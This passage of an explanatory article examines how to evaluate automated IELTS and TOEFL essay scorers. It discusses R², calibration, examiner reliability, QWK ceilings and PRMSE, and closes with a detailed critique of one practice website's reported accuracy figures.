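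Casabianca and colleagues studied a writing task on which the program was very accurate. Test takers described a picture, and human markers gave them 0 to 2 points. The human scores had a mean of 1.43 and a standard deviation of 0.63, compared with 1.42 and 0.57 for the program, so k was about 0.90. The correlation with a single human marker also works out at about 0.90, so the program's slightly narrower spread was almost exactly the one that maximizes R², which was about 0.81 (own calculation).

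Stretching compressed scores can therefore make them worse. In Rangel and Davalos's study, the median correlation between model and human scores was 0.53 (a rank correlation, so only a rough stand-in for r). At that correlation, a model spread of 0.62 times the human spread is already slightly too wide to minimise squared error. An unbiased model with those figures would have an R² of about 0.27, and stretching its scores to the full human spread would cut R² to 0.06 (own calculation).

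Their calibration experiment supports the same conclusion. They used 100 human-scored essays to learn new boundaries between the score levels, then applied the boundaries to the remaining essays. For the best single model, the recalibrated scores reached the ends of the scale far more often, but QWK fell from 0.575 to 0.538, and the share of essays with errors of two or more points rose from 6.6% to 19.6%. This was partly because the model produced only whole numbers, which left few places to put a boundary. Averaging the three best models before setting the boundaries gave a QWK of 0.621, and adding essay length to that average gave 0.758.

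Rangel and Davalos conclude that calibration is what limits these models. Missing information seems to limit them at least as much, because the big improvement came from adding a new input. That input is awkward because the human scores in this dataset depend heavily on length, and the paper advises against using length as a scoring feature for consequential decisions.

Developers who rescale predictions also have to choose between higher agreement and smaller errors. Wang and Dorans (2021), in *Impact of Categorization and Scaling on Classification Agreement and Prediction Accuracy Statistics*, found that giving predictions the same mean and variability as the target raises kappa and QWK but makes the predictions less accurate. For example, if a program's scores have the right average and a correlation of 0.7 with the target, a standard deviation 0.7 times the target's gives an R² of 0.49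 and a QWK of 0.66. Matching the target's standard deviation raises QWK to 0.70, which just reaches the usual pass mark, but increases the squared errors and so lowers R² to 0.40 (own calculation).

Casabianca and colleagues note that a test provider can adjust the mean and spread of a program's scores after building it, but not the correlation. Improving the correlation requires better inputs, a better model or more training essays.

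### When the test essays are alike

One reasonable complaint about R² is that it depends on how much the examiner's marks vary, so it can fall even when the average error shrinks. On the five essays in the invented set that the examiner marked 6.0 or 6.5, the program is always within half a band, and its MAE is 0.30, compared with 0.50 for the full set. But its R² is −1.5, compared with 0.50 for the full set.

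The program is the same, but the five reference scores are so close together that guessing 6.3 every time is off by only 0.2 or 0.3, and the program is less accurate than that. Statisticians call this narrow spread of scores restricted range. It can easily arise with a practice tool whose users are mostly aiming for the same band.

Narrowing the range also lowers the R² that even the best program can reach. Examiners' scores contain some random error, which makes up more of the variation in scores when the essays are similar in quality. Uto defines reliability as the share of the variance in human scores that reflects real differences between essays. Suppose the standard deviation of examiner error is 0.4 bands. If the standard deviation of true quality is one band, reliability is 0.86, and a program that predicted true quality perfectly would have an R² of 0.86. If the standard deviation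 of true quality is half a band, both figures fall to 0.61 (own calculation).

R² depends on how much the human scores vary, so values from different sets of essays shouldn't be compared. A program with an RMSE of 0.7 bands gets an R² of 0.51 where the human standard deviation is 1.0 and exactly 0 where it is 0.7. A negative value is still useful to someone who wants to separate 6.0 essays from 6.5 essays, because it shows that the program can't do it. "100% within half a band" wouldn't show this, and the percentages also rise as the range of scores narrows, even if every essay gets the same guess. Developers should report R² with the standard deviation of the reference scores, on essays as varied as the people who will use the tool.

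### An average that nobody knew in advance

The benchmark in R² uses the average of the test essays' reference scores, which nobody has until the examiners finish marking. This gives it an unfair advantage, because in practice a dummy scorer would have to use an average from earlier essays.

*The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines R² as a comparison between two prediction models, one of which always predicts the average of the training data. If that average comes from n essays, the expected squared error of the constant guess is the variance times (n + 1) ÷ n. This is 1% above the variance with 100 essays and 10% above it with 10, so a smaller training set makes the benchmark easier to beat.

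The advantage is larger when the new candidates differ from the old ones. If earlier essays averaged 6.0 and the new ones average 6.5 with a standard deviation of one band, a constant guess of 6.0 has an average squared error of 1.25, compared with 1.00 for a constant guess of 6.5. A program with an average squared error of 1.10 then has an R² of −0.10 against the new average but 0.12 against the old one (own calculation). Both figures are valid, but the second is closer to what the program would add in practice, because a scorer is supposed to detect that a new group writes better.

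The benchmark is too easy in another respect. Hydrologists have criticised using the long-term average as a comparison for rivers with strong seasons, where predicting the usual flow for each calendar day is much more accurate. For essays, the obvious stronger benchmark is word count. On the dataset of school essays that Rangel and Davalos used, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* reports a correlation of 0.71 between human scores and length. A straight line fitted to word count would have an R² of about 0.50 there (own calculation). A program with an R² of 0.40 on those essays would predict scores much better than the average does, but worse than word count alone.

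### How many essays it takes

Small test sets make R² very imprecise. A program might have the right average, half the spread of the human scores and a true R² of zero. If scores follow a normal curve, the standard error of its R² on 100 essays is about 0.10, so results anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2 would be unsurprising. The test would need about 9,400 essays for a measured R² of −0.02 to be two standard errors below zero (own calculation). *IELTS Writing Revision Platform with Automated Essay Scoring and Adaptive Feedback* (Ramancauskas and Ramancauske, 2025) reports an R² of −0.024 for a rule-based scorer on 100 essays. This is no evidence that the scorer was worse than always predicting the average score, or that it had any skill.

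Hawinkel and colleagues complain that researchers usually report R² without any measure of uncertainty. They provide a standard error that accounts for the numerator and denominator coming from the same essays, and a test of whether a model predicts better than the constant guess.

Even a large negative R² can be uncertain when the sample is small. For the severe scorer in the table, the standard error on 100 essays would be about 0.25, so its R² of −0.41 is less than two standard errors below zero. Its average error would be much more precise, at 0.9 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.08 (own calculation). A sample of 100 essays would therefore show clearly that the program marks too low, even if it couldn't settle whether R² is negative.

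### What a negative value proves

If the test set is large and varied enough, a negative R² shows that the program's scores, as they stand, have a larger total squared error than a single constant guess. The program can still do better than that guess on other measures. On essays as varied as the invented ten, the earlier program that gets three essays in four exactly right and misses the fourth by two bands has an R² of −0.11, but its MAE is 0.50, compared with 0.70 for the constant guess. Rare, very large errors are a different fault from severity, and a developer would look for them in the individual essays.

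The correlation (r) is the main guide to whether the fault is only miscalibration. If a developer publishes both R² and r, anyone can subtract R² from r² to see how much R² the program loses because of the average and spread of its scores. A clearly positive r with a negative R² means that the program can rank essays but reports scores on the wrong scale. The developer can test this by choosing a correction on one set of marked essays and recomputing R² on another. If R² becomes clearly positive, miscalibration was the problem. Adding the same amount to every score may not be enough, though. The median model in Rangel and Davalos's study scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low, so the two groups need corrections in opposite directions.

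If r is close to zero on a large and varied set of essays, the program has failed at the task itself, because its scores have almost no linear relationship with the examiners' judgements, and shifting or rescaling them won't create one. A negative r is worse, though it may only mean that someone mixed up the data columns.

The cause makes no difference to a candidate until someone corrects it. If an essay deserves 6.5 and a program that scores too harshly gives it 5.5, the candidate is a band short, no matter how well the program ranks essays.

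## Choosing the essays and allowing for disagreement between examiners

The reference score may come from a tired examiner, a private tutor or another program, but every figure so far is calculated as if it were correct. The essay may also have been in the scorer's training data. Both the source of the score and any such overlap affect a benchmark result, as does the quality of the scorer.

### Where the essays come from

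The best essays for a benchmark are live scripts, written by candidates under exam conditions and marked by certified examiners. Test owners hold these scripts, and outside developers rarely get them. IELTS had 103 examiners mark 882 responses in a field trial when it revised its band descriptors. IELTS reports that in a later study, 100 examiners marked 1,000 responses with the old wording and again with the new.

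Published samples are the next best source. Official websites and practice books print answers with an examiner's band and comments, so the scores are trustworthy. But there are few samples, and publishers have reason to pick essays that illustrate a band clearly, so borderline essays, on which examiners and programs are most likely to disagree, are probably under-represented.

Most developers of practice tools use collections of IELTS essays from Kaggle and Hugging Face, two websites where anyone can upload a dataset. The bands can often be traced only to the uploader's account or the website the essays were copied from. Candidates can't take their scripts home, so an essay labelled "real exam" is usually a reconstruction from memory. Their results give one band for the whole Writing section, so even an official band reflects Task 1 as well as the essay. Unofficial bands may come from a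 teacher, a paid correction service, a stranger on a forum or a language model. If a language model assigned the bands, a benchmark of another language model would measure how well the two models agree.

Research datasets have better records of how essays were scored. ELLIPSE, a public set of essays by English learners, has 3,911 training essays and 2,571 test essays. Two people drawn at random from a pool of 26 trained raters scored each essay. The essays from the 2012 Hewlett competition, known as ASAP, are less well documented. Uto points out that the documentation leaves out whether the same pairs of raters worked together throughout. Neither dataset uses IELTS bands, so a developer can't use them to find out whether an IELTS tool marks half a band low.

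An affordable way to make an anonymous IELTS set usable is to pay certified examiners to re-mark a random sample without seeing the existing bands. The average difference between the two sets of marks shows whether the original marker was severe or lenient, and the correlation shows how consistent the marks are. If the two sets barely agree, the new marks can at least serve as a small test set.

A random sample will also contain few very strong essays. If scores follow a normal curve centred on 6.5 with a standard deviation of one band, only about four essays in 100 would be at band 8.5 or above. A developer who wants to know how the program treats strong writers has to add more of their essays. But a test set with equal numbers at every band has a wider spread of scores than real candidates do, which inflates R² and QWK. The solution is to report the errors for each band separately, then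 weight the essays to match the real candidates before computing overall figures. IELTS's *Test statistics* includes score distributions that could supply the weights.

### Essays and questions the program has already seen

Language models learn from web text, which may include published IELTS samples and their bands. A model that has memorised an essay and its band can return the right band without assessing the essay. Developers can avoid this by testing on essays that have never been online or that were written after the model's training data ends. Developers who rely mainly on public essays can check for memorisation with a smaller unpublished set. A program that does much better on the public essays than on similar unpublished ones was probably trained on some of them.

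When developers train their own scorer, test essays usually leak into the training set through duplication. Two collections copied from the same website may contain the same essay with different spacing, so splitting the combined file at random can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. Near-copies, such as two drafts by one learner or several essays built on one memorised template, cause the same problem. Developers should group copies and near-copies before splitting the file and keep each group within one set.

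The fairest test uses essays on questions that were left out of training, because exams introduce new questions all the time. If the test essays answer the same questions as the training essays, a program can seem more accurate than it would be on a new question. For example, it may learn that essays about traffic tend to get higher marks when they mention "congestion charges", which won't help it mark essays about zoos.

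Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010), in *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, measured how much worse e-rater, the ETS program, performs on questions it was not trained on. They used TOEFL essays on 26 questions, from 205,566 test records. For each question, they trained the program on essays about the other 25 and then scored new essays about the one left out. QWK with a human rater was 0.72, compared with 0.73 for versions trained on the same question. The gap between the program's average mark and the human average changed more noticeably, from a typical 0.01 standard deviations to 0.07 on unseen questions.

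Human raters may account for some of that gap. Attali and colleagues compared the essay scores with the same people's reading, listening and speaking scores, and found that human standards drifted between questions about as much as the program's did. The loss was also small partly because the version of e-rater they tested on unseen questions used features such as grammar, organisation and word length and ignored topic vocabulary. A neural network that chooses its own features could lose more, and its developer would have to test it on unseen questions to find out.

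### How far 100 essays can go

Suppose a program matches the examiner's band on 17 of 100 essays. Another 100 essays from the same source would give a somewhat different count. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of essays, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.17 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 11% to 26%. The next table (own calculation) shows how this interval narrows with more essays and also gives the interval for a half-band accuracy of 63%.

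| Essays | Exact match of 17% | Half-band accuracy of 63% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% to 26% | 53% to 72% |
| 400 | 14% to 21% | 58% to 68% |
| 1,000 | 15% to 19% | 60% to 66% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many essays. Giving every essay the same score would get about 20% exact matches on essays with a spread of one band, so 17 matches in 100 don't show whether the program is better or worse than that.

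Comparing two programs on the same essays takes less data than comparing them on different ones, because essays that both get right or both get wrong can be left out of the comparison. Suppose that, on the same 100 essays, program A has 17 exact matches and program B has 25, including 10 essays that both match. A alone is right on 7 essays and B alone on 15. If the programs were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 13% of the time (own calculation), so B's lead of eight percentage points is weak evidence that it is better.

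These calculations assume that the essays are independent. If 100 essays are split evenly between five questions, and the program is a little harsh on one question, 20 essays share that error. Even if differences between questions account for only 5% of the variation in the program's errors, the 100 essays measure its average error only as precisely as about 51 independent ones would (own calculation). Fifty questions with two essays each would be much better.

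### A score with an error in it

A larger sample doesn't make the examiners any more accurate. Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of test scores, describes an examiner's mark with a simple model:

Observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average score an essay would get from a very large number of examiners. It can differ from the essay's real quality, because if every examiner overrates long essays, the true scores of those essays will be too high. The model assumes that an examiner's errors average zero and are unrelated to the true score and to other examiners' errors.

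Under those assumptions, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. This gives a formula for reliability, written ρ:

ρ = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

We can't observe true scores, but we can estimate ρ by having two examiners mark the same essays independently. Their errors are unrelated, so any correlation between their marks comes from the true scores. If both examiners have the same error variance, this correlation equals ρ.

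Averaging the scores of two such examiners cancels some of the error. The average has a reliability of 2ρ ÷ (1 + ρ), which is 0.82 when each examiner has a reliability of 0.70.

### How closely IELTS and TOEFL examiners agree

IELTS reports an inter-rater reliability of 0.92 for Writing in 2024–25. If candidates' scores had a standard deviation of one band, the standard deviation of an examiner's error would be only 0.28 of a band (own calculation).

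That figure, however, comes from a selected group of scripts. IELTS automatically re-marks a Writing test when its score is markedly different from the candidate's Listening and Reading scores, and the 0.92 comes from comparing the original marks with these re-marks. Some of the tests were flagged because the first examiner made a mistake, which would lower the coefficient. Others were flagged because the candidate's writing really is much better or worse than their other skills, and if that gives the group an unusually wide spread of writing scores, it raises the coefficient. The reliability for ordinary IELTS scripts could therefore be higher or lower than 0.92.

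TOEFL's published figures are lower. In the 2006–07 data that Attali and colleagues used, two raters' scores for the same essay had a correlation of 0.70. For the email and online discussion tasks in the 2026 version of the test, *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 in a random sample of 1,914 responses scored by two people. The two figures come from different tasks and groups of test takers, so the rise doesn't prove that raters have become more consistent.

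Test providers also publish reliabilities for the whole Writing section, which measure something different. For the pre-2026 test, ETS's *Reliability and Comparability of TOEFL iBT Scores* gives a reliability of 0.80 for how consistently people performed across the section's two tasks. It also gives a correlation of 0.84 between the writing scores of about 2,500 people who took the test twice within 14 days in 2024. In *Maintaining Score Quality on the Enhanced TOEFL iBT Test*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated replacing one task with a shorter one, and reliability across tasks fell from 0.80 to 0.76. They had only 111 test takers, who were weaker than average. For the 2026 section, Manna and colleagues report a reliability of 0.87.

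The reliability of a writing section reflects everything that makes a person's score vary, including the topic and how well they slept. A university needs to know about that variation, but someone benchmarking an essay scorer needs to know how closely examiners agree when they read the same essay, because the program is given that essay too.

### What a perfect scorer would get

The model shows why a perfect scorer's R² equals the reliability of the reference, here a single examiner. The scorer returns every essay's true score, so it differs from the examiner only by the examiner's error. The variance of that error is (1 − ρ) times the variance of the reference scores. Therefore:

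R² of a perfect scorer = 1 − (1 − ρ) = ρ

Now replace the perfect scorer with a second examiner who is exactly as good as the first. The difference between their marks contains two independent errors, so the average squared difference doubles:

R² of a second examiner = 1 − 2(1 − ρ) = 2ρ − 1

This is negative whenever ρ is below 0.5, so a competent human can do worse on R² than a constant guess if the marks are noisy enough. The table below (own calculation) adds the MAE in bands, assuming normally distributed errors, unrounded scores and a standard deviation of one band in the reference scores.

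| Reliability of one examiner | R², perfect scorer | R², second examiner | MAE, perfect scorer | MAE, second examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.62 | 0.87 |

An MAE of 0.6 would be poor if the examiners were as consistent as IELTS reports its own to be. If the examiners' reliability were 0.70, a second human would do about as well, and if it were 0.40, no scorer could do better.

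Disagreement between examiners can excuse only some bad results. Published reliabilities for IELTS and TOEFL examiners range from 0.70 to 0.92. At those levels, a second examiner would have an R² between 0.40 and 0.84, so a program with an R² near zero against marks that reliable is much worse than an examiner. Against anonymous bands from the internet, the same result is ambiguous until someone measures how reliable the bands are.

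### Uto's ceilings for QWK

Uto shows that the QWK between two human raters, which researchers often take as the best that a program could achieve, is too low an estimate of that limit. Uto also derives two alternatives for the common case where the reference is the average of two raters' scores. Here ρ₁ is the reliability of one rater and ρ_Y is the reliability of the average.

The theoretical ceiling is the QWK of a program that knows every true score. The correlation between the true scores and the average of the two raters is the square root of ρ_Y. QWK nearly equals the correlation when the program's scores have the same mean and spread as the reference, so:

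Theoretical ceiling ≈ √ρ_Y

The human-like ceiling is the QWK of a program whose errors are as large as one rater's. Its correlation with the average is lower, because its own scores contain errors too:

Human-like ceiling ≈ √(ρ₁ × ρ_Y)

With ρ₁ at 0.70, ρ_Y is 0.82. The theoretical ceiling is then 0.91 and the human-like ceiling 0.76, while the two raters' QWK with each other is at most 0.70 (own calculation). A program could score 0.72, "beat human agreement" and still make larger errors than a single rater. This is possible because the program is compared with an average, in which some of the noise cancels out, while each rater is compared with another individual.

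Uto tested the formulas on simulated essays, for which the true scores are known. Each run had 1,000 essays with true scores from 0 to 10 and two simulated raters who added random errors, and Uto repeated it 100 times at each of five noise levels. Here are the three noisiest:

| Standard deviation of rater error | Actual QWK of true scores | Theoretical ceiling | Human-like ceiling | QWK between raters |
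|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.961 | 0.972 | 0.919 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 0.890 | 0.901 | 0.749 | 0.683 |
| 3 | 0.797 | 0.806 | 0.563 | 0.482 |

The estimated ceiling is about 0.01 too high in each row, which hardly matters. Agreement between raters falls much faster than the ceiling as noise grows. With the noisiest raters, agreement is 0.48, while a perfect program would get 0.80.

On real essays, Uto compared the ceilings with BERT, a widely used transformer, and with the published results of a stronger model for each dataset (NPCR for ASAP and MTAA for ELLIPSE). These are averages over eight essay questions in ASAP and six aspects of writing in ELLIPSE:

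| Dataset | QWK between raters | Human-like ceiling | Theoretical ceiling | BERT | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.752 | 0.817 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.816 | 0.538 | 0.685 |

On ELLIPSE, BERT beats the agreement between raters but not the human-like ceiling. The stronger models beat both on average, though NPCR falls short of the human-like ceiling on three of the eight ASAP questions. Their developers used slightly different reference scores or a different split of the essays, so small gaps mean little. All the models are well short of the theoretical ceiling.

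The ELLIPSE figures also imply a reliability of about 0.50 for one rater scoring one aspect of an essay (own calculation). By the formula above, the R² of one trained ELLIPSE rater against another would be close to zero, so real human raters can do no better than a constant guess on this measure.

When the reference is a single rater, the same reasoning gives a maximum correlation of √ρ₁. In the TOEFL study by Attali and colleagues, e-rater's correlation with the first human rater on unseen questions was 0.76, higher than the second human's 0.70 but below the maximum of √0.70, or 0.84. A program can correlate better than a second human because it can be free of the random lapses that lower a human's correlation.

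Uto's ceilings have no confidence intervals yet, and they depend on the raters' errors being independent. If two raters share a bias, they agree more than they should, which makes both the estimated reliability and the ceiling too high.

### PRMSE: measuring error against the true score

A ceiling helps a reader interpret a score that examiner error has already lowered. The proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE, removes the effect of that error from the score itself. It has the same form as R², but with the true score in place of the examiner's mark:

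PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error against the true scores) ÷ (variance of the true scores)

The true scores are unknown, but both parts of the fraction can be estimated if two examiners mark the same essays. Half the average squared difference between their marks estimates the error variance of one examiner. Subtracting this from the program's average squared error against a single examiner gives its estimated average squared error against the true scores. Subtracting it from the variance of that examiner's marks gives the estimated variance of the true scores.

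Suppose the marks have a variance of 1.0, the examiner's error variance is 0.30, and the program's average squared error is 0.50. R² is then 1 − 0.50 ÷ 1.0 = 0.50. Subtracting the examiner's error variance from both the program's error and the variance of the marks leaves 0.20 and 0.70, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.70 = 0.71.

PRMSE simplifies algebraically to R² ÷ ρ, where R² is the program's and ρ is the correlation between human markers. For the picture-description task in the study by Casabianca and colleagues, R² was about 0.81 and ρ was 0.823, so the formula gives 0.98. They report a PRMSE of 0.986.

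A negative R² also stays negative under the shortcut. Dividing −0.20 by a reliability of 0.40 gives −0.50, so allowing for noisy examiners makes a bad result look worse. A program as good as a second examiner with that reliability would score exactly −0.50, because PRMSE corrects for errors in the reference scores but not for the program's own errors.

In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) tested PRMSE in a simulation with 10,000 responses. They gave each response a true score and simulated 200 raters in four groups, along with 25 scoring programs that ranged from useless to nearly perfect. The average correlation between raters was 0.40 in the least consistent group and 0.80 in the most consistent.

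They first compared one program's predictions, which had an R² of 0.80 against the true scores, with scores from many pairs of raters. The R² against the average of a pair's scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, depending on the pair. PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 for the same predictions.

Next, they gave each of the 25 programs its own pair of raters, as happens when research teams publish results on different datasets. Correlation, QWK and R² separated out the useless programs but mixed up many of the others. Some researchers try to correct for rater quality by subtracting the agreement between human and program from the agreement between two humans. That failed too, ranking some nearly perfect programs below mediocre ones. PRMSE put the groups in the right order.

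If all the programs are compared against the same marks, PRMSE doesn't change their ranking, so a developer choosing between two models on one test set doesn't need it. It is useful for comparing results across test sets and for working out how much of a poor R² is due to disagreement between examiners.

The drawback is the amount of double marking required. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 essays with two marks, or about 500 if the raters' correlation is above 0.65. With only 100 double-marked essays, estimates for the same program ranged over 0.12 when raters agreed well and 1.01 when they agreed poorly. Some estimates were around 1.6, which is impossible for a real proportion and a sign that the sample is too small. The number of double-marked essays matters, not their share of the test set, so a developer can have most essays marked once and a subset marked twice. The subset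 has to be random, which rules out re-marks like those used for the IELTS figure of 0.92.

### Examiners who are consistently harsh

Ceilings and PRMSE account for random error, but not for an examiner's consistent harshness. This error doesn't average out over more essays, and it doesn't show up in the correlation with a second examiner.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, describe this habit and a second one, centrality, in which a rater avoids the ends of the scale. They cite research showing that large effects of this kind are uncommon in the big, well-trained pools of raters that testing companies use. A developer who hires three tutors has less protection because one unusual marker supplies a third of the scores.

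The usual remedy is the many-facet Rasch model, which IELTS used to analyse its field trial. It estimates the quality of each piece of writing and the severity of each examiner together. For any two neighbouring bands, the logarithm of the odds of getting the higher one is:

Quality of the essay − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the examiner − difficulty of that step on the scale

The model can separate a harsh examiner from weak essays only if examiners mark some of the same essays. If examiner A marks one pile and examiner B another, A's average could be lower because A is stricter or because the essays are weaker. When both mark the same essays, the difference between their marks shows who is stricter.

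Correcting for raters' habits can change which system ranks first. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 human ratings of news summaries, mostly written by AI systems. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems, but after the correction for the 15 raters, two models trained on human feedback ranked above it. The raters' agreement was only poor to moderate, with QWKs from 0.31 to 0.50, so the new order is also uncertain.

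The cheapest way to protect an essay benchmark from one examiner's harshness or leniency is to spread the essays randomly over as many certified examiners as the budget allows and give each examiner some essays that others also mark. If one examiner marks everything and the program's average is half a band higher than the examiner's, no one can tell from the data whether the program is lenient or the examiner is harsh.

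## An IELTS scorer with negative R², read figure by figure

Ramancauskas and Ramancauske built a website for practising IELTS Writing and measured the accuracy of its scorer as they redesigned it. Users submit an essay up to three times and get a predicted band, a percentage grade and advice each time. The first two scorers used hand-written rules, and the third used DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. The reference scores came from a Kaggle collection of IELTS essays, so nobody can be sure who assigned them.

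| Figure | Original rules | Revised rules | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test essays | 100 | the same 100 | 300 |
| Exact match | 13% | 17% | not given |
| Half-band accuracy | 47% | 60% | 45.2% |
| One-band accuracy | not given | not given | 74.8% |
| MAE, in bands | 1.27 | 1.14 | 0.666 |
| R² | −0.0242 | −0.0052 | 0.354 |
| Correlation (r) | not given | not given | 0.601 |

The paper's own table gives the fall in MAE between the two sets of rules as 0.013 bands. This is a misprint for 0.13.

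### What the rules measured

The rules covered the four IELTS criteria. The original version scored grammar with a model trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and vocabulary by counting academic words. Essays under 250 words got low marks for task achievement. On the 100 test essays, the grammar marks were too strict, the vocabulary marks were inconsistent and the best essays scored too low.

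The developers then replaced the CoLA model with LanguageTool, a grammar checker, and based the vocabulary mark on the proportion of sophisticated words. They also softened the length rule so the task mark rose steadily with word count, up to 250 words. They found that long essays and complex vocabulary could still fool the scorer.

Both versions bunched their scores around band 6. Human scores for the 100 essays ran from 5.0 to 9.0, but the original version scored most of them between 5.5 and 6.5. The revised version scored most of them between 5.5 and 7.0, and essays that deserved 7.5 or more still scored too low.

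Using the same essays for both versions makes the comparison more precise, but the developers chose their repairs after studying the errors on those essays, so some of the improvement may not carry over to others. The rise from 13 to 17 exact matches is weak evidence. Even if no essay lost its match, a four-to-nothing split in either direction would happen by chance one time in eight (own calculation). The gain of 13 essays in half-band accuracy is more convincing.

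### A model that stops reading after 256 tokens

The DistilBERT model turns the essay into a list of numbers and adds measured features, including word count, sentence length, lexical diversity and punctuation density. A regression head converts these into a decimal band. The developers kept parts of the network fixed during training to limit overfitting, but the model still did better on its training essays, with an R² of 0.495 against 0.354 on the test essays.

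The model processes only the first 256 tokens of each essay, or roughly 200 to 220 words (own estimate), because punctuation marks take up tokens and the tokeniser splits rarer words into pieces. Task 2 requires at least 250 words, so the model misses the end of almost every acceptable Task 2 essay, usually including the conclusion. Ramancauskas and Ramancauske argue that the first 256 tokens preserve most of the content, but the task response criterion covers how well the whole argument develops. The model also gets the full word count as a separate feature, so it can score an essay higher for its length without processing the extra words.

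Truncation probably removes the most text from strong writers' essays. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) reports that average length rose steadily with score in a large set of argumentative student essays. If IELTS essays follow the same pattern, truncation may be one reason the model underrates essays at bands 8 and 9.

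DistilBERT can read 512 tokens, enough for nearly all Task 2 essays. Nguyen's (2026) *Does Continued Pretraining on a Learner Corpus Improve Automated Essay Scoring* used that limit with the same Kaggle collection and got a correlation of 0.737, compared with 0.601 for the practice website. The longer limit may not be the only reason for the higher correlation, because Nguyen also removed duplicates and used only Task 2 essays.

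### Why half-band accuracy fell while R² rose

The change to DistilBERT raised R² from about zero to 0.354 but lowered half-band accuracy from 60% to 45.2%. Ramancauskas and Ramancauske acknowledge that the half-band figure "didn't seem to show much improvement". They suggest that one-band accuracy gives a truer picture and that the larger test set made the results more stable. They didn't report one-band accuracy for the rules, so we can't tell whether it improved.

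Rounding is the most likely explanation. The rule-based versions have exact matches, which suggests that they gave whole and half bands. The DistilBERT model gives decimals, and the paper leaves out its exact-match rate, which would be close to zero without rounding. If the errors follow a normal curve, as the paper's error plots suggest, an MAE of 0.666 corresponds to an RMSE of about 0.835. As in the earlier rounding example, a scorer with errors of this size gets 45% of its scores within half a band and 77% within one band before rounding, close to the published 45.2% and 74.8%. After rounding, it gets 63% within half a band.

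On that estimate, the new model is only about three percentage points ahead of the revised rules on half-band accuracy. The rules do well on this measure because, like a constant guess, they stay near the middle of the scale, where many essays score. The revised rules matched 17% of human scores exactly and came within half a band on 60%. Giving every essay 6.5 would achieve 20% and 55% if human scores had a standard deviation of one band. R² also counts how large the errors are on essays scored more than half a band off, so it shows more of the model's improvement.

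The different test essays could also have contributed, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a fall this large. With test sets of 100 and 300 essays, two equally good scorers would differ by 15 points about one time in 100 (own calculation). The set of 100 may have had a larger share of essays from the middle of the scale, which would have helped the rules.

### An average error that doesn't fit

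The MAE of the rule-based versions is hard to reconcile with their other figures. With the revised rules, 17 of the 100 essays received the exact band and another 43 were within half a band. Those 43 can add at most 21.5 bands to the total error, but an MAE of 1.14 means a total of 114. The other 40 essays must therefore account for at least 92.5 bands, an average of at least 2.3 per essay.

The same calculation for both versions:

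| | Original rules | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| Total error on 100 essays, in bands | 127 | 114 |
| Most that the essays within half a band can add | 17 | 21.5 |
| Essays more than half a band off | 53 | 40 |
| Their average error, at least | 2.1 | 2.3 |

Errors that large don't match the score ranges in the paper. If the revised rules scored essays between 5.5 and 7.0, and humans scored them between 5.0 and 9.0, the program could overrate an essay by two bands at most. A larger error could only occur on an essay that humans scored at 8.0 or above. Such essays are usually rare, at about 11 in 100 if scores follow a normal curve centred on 6.5 with a standard deviation of one band (own calculation).

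A few very wrong scores outside the usual range could raise both the MAE and the squared error. The smallest average squared error that fits the revised version's percentages and MAE is 2.25. Since R² is almost zero, the variance of the human scores must be about as large as the average squared error, so their standard deviation must be at least 1.5 bands. Even if the human scores were spread evenly over every half band from 5.0 to 9.0, their standard deviation would be only 1.3 (own calculation).

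Other work on the Kaggle collection suggests that the human scores have a much smaller spread. Because R² can't exceed r², their standard deviation can't exceed the RMSE divided by √(1 − r²). Nguyen's BERT model had an RMSE of 0.632 and a correlation of 0.785 on Task 2 essays, which gives a maximum of about 1.02 bands. *Large Language Models For Second Language English Writing Assessments* (Qiu, Yan and Cai, 2024) tested RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 214 Task 2 essays from the collection, and its results give a maximum of about 1.1 (own calculation). If the standard deviation of the whole collection is near 1.0, a random sample of 100 essays is very unlikely to have one of 1.5.

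The Kaggle collection also contains Task 1 answers, which need only 150 words. If some were among the 100 essays, the 250-word rule would have lowered their scores unfairly. That could explain some large errors, but the near-zero R² would still require an improbably wide spread of human scores.

A mix-up of units seems more likely. The paper also gives the two MAEs as 14.10% and 12.64%, which are 1.27 and 1.14 bands divided by nine. Since the website produces a percentage grade as well as a band, the developers may have measured the error in percentage points and then converted it to bands. If the percentage grade isn't the band divided by nine, the converted figure isn't the average error in bands. Checking this would require the 100 pairs of scores.

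The paper's main claim of progress depends on these MAEs, which Ramancauskas and Ramancauske say "essentially halved" when they switched to DistilBERT. The published values fall by 42%, from 1.14 to 0.666. It is safer to compare DistilBERT with a constant guess, which gives every essay the same score. An R² of 0.354 and an RMSE of 0.835 imply that the human scores had a standard deviation of about 1.04 bands, so a constant guess would have an MAE of about 0.83. DistilBERT's MAE is 20% lower than that (own calculation).

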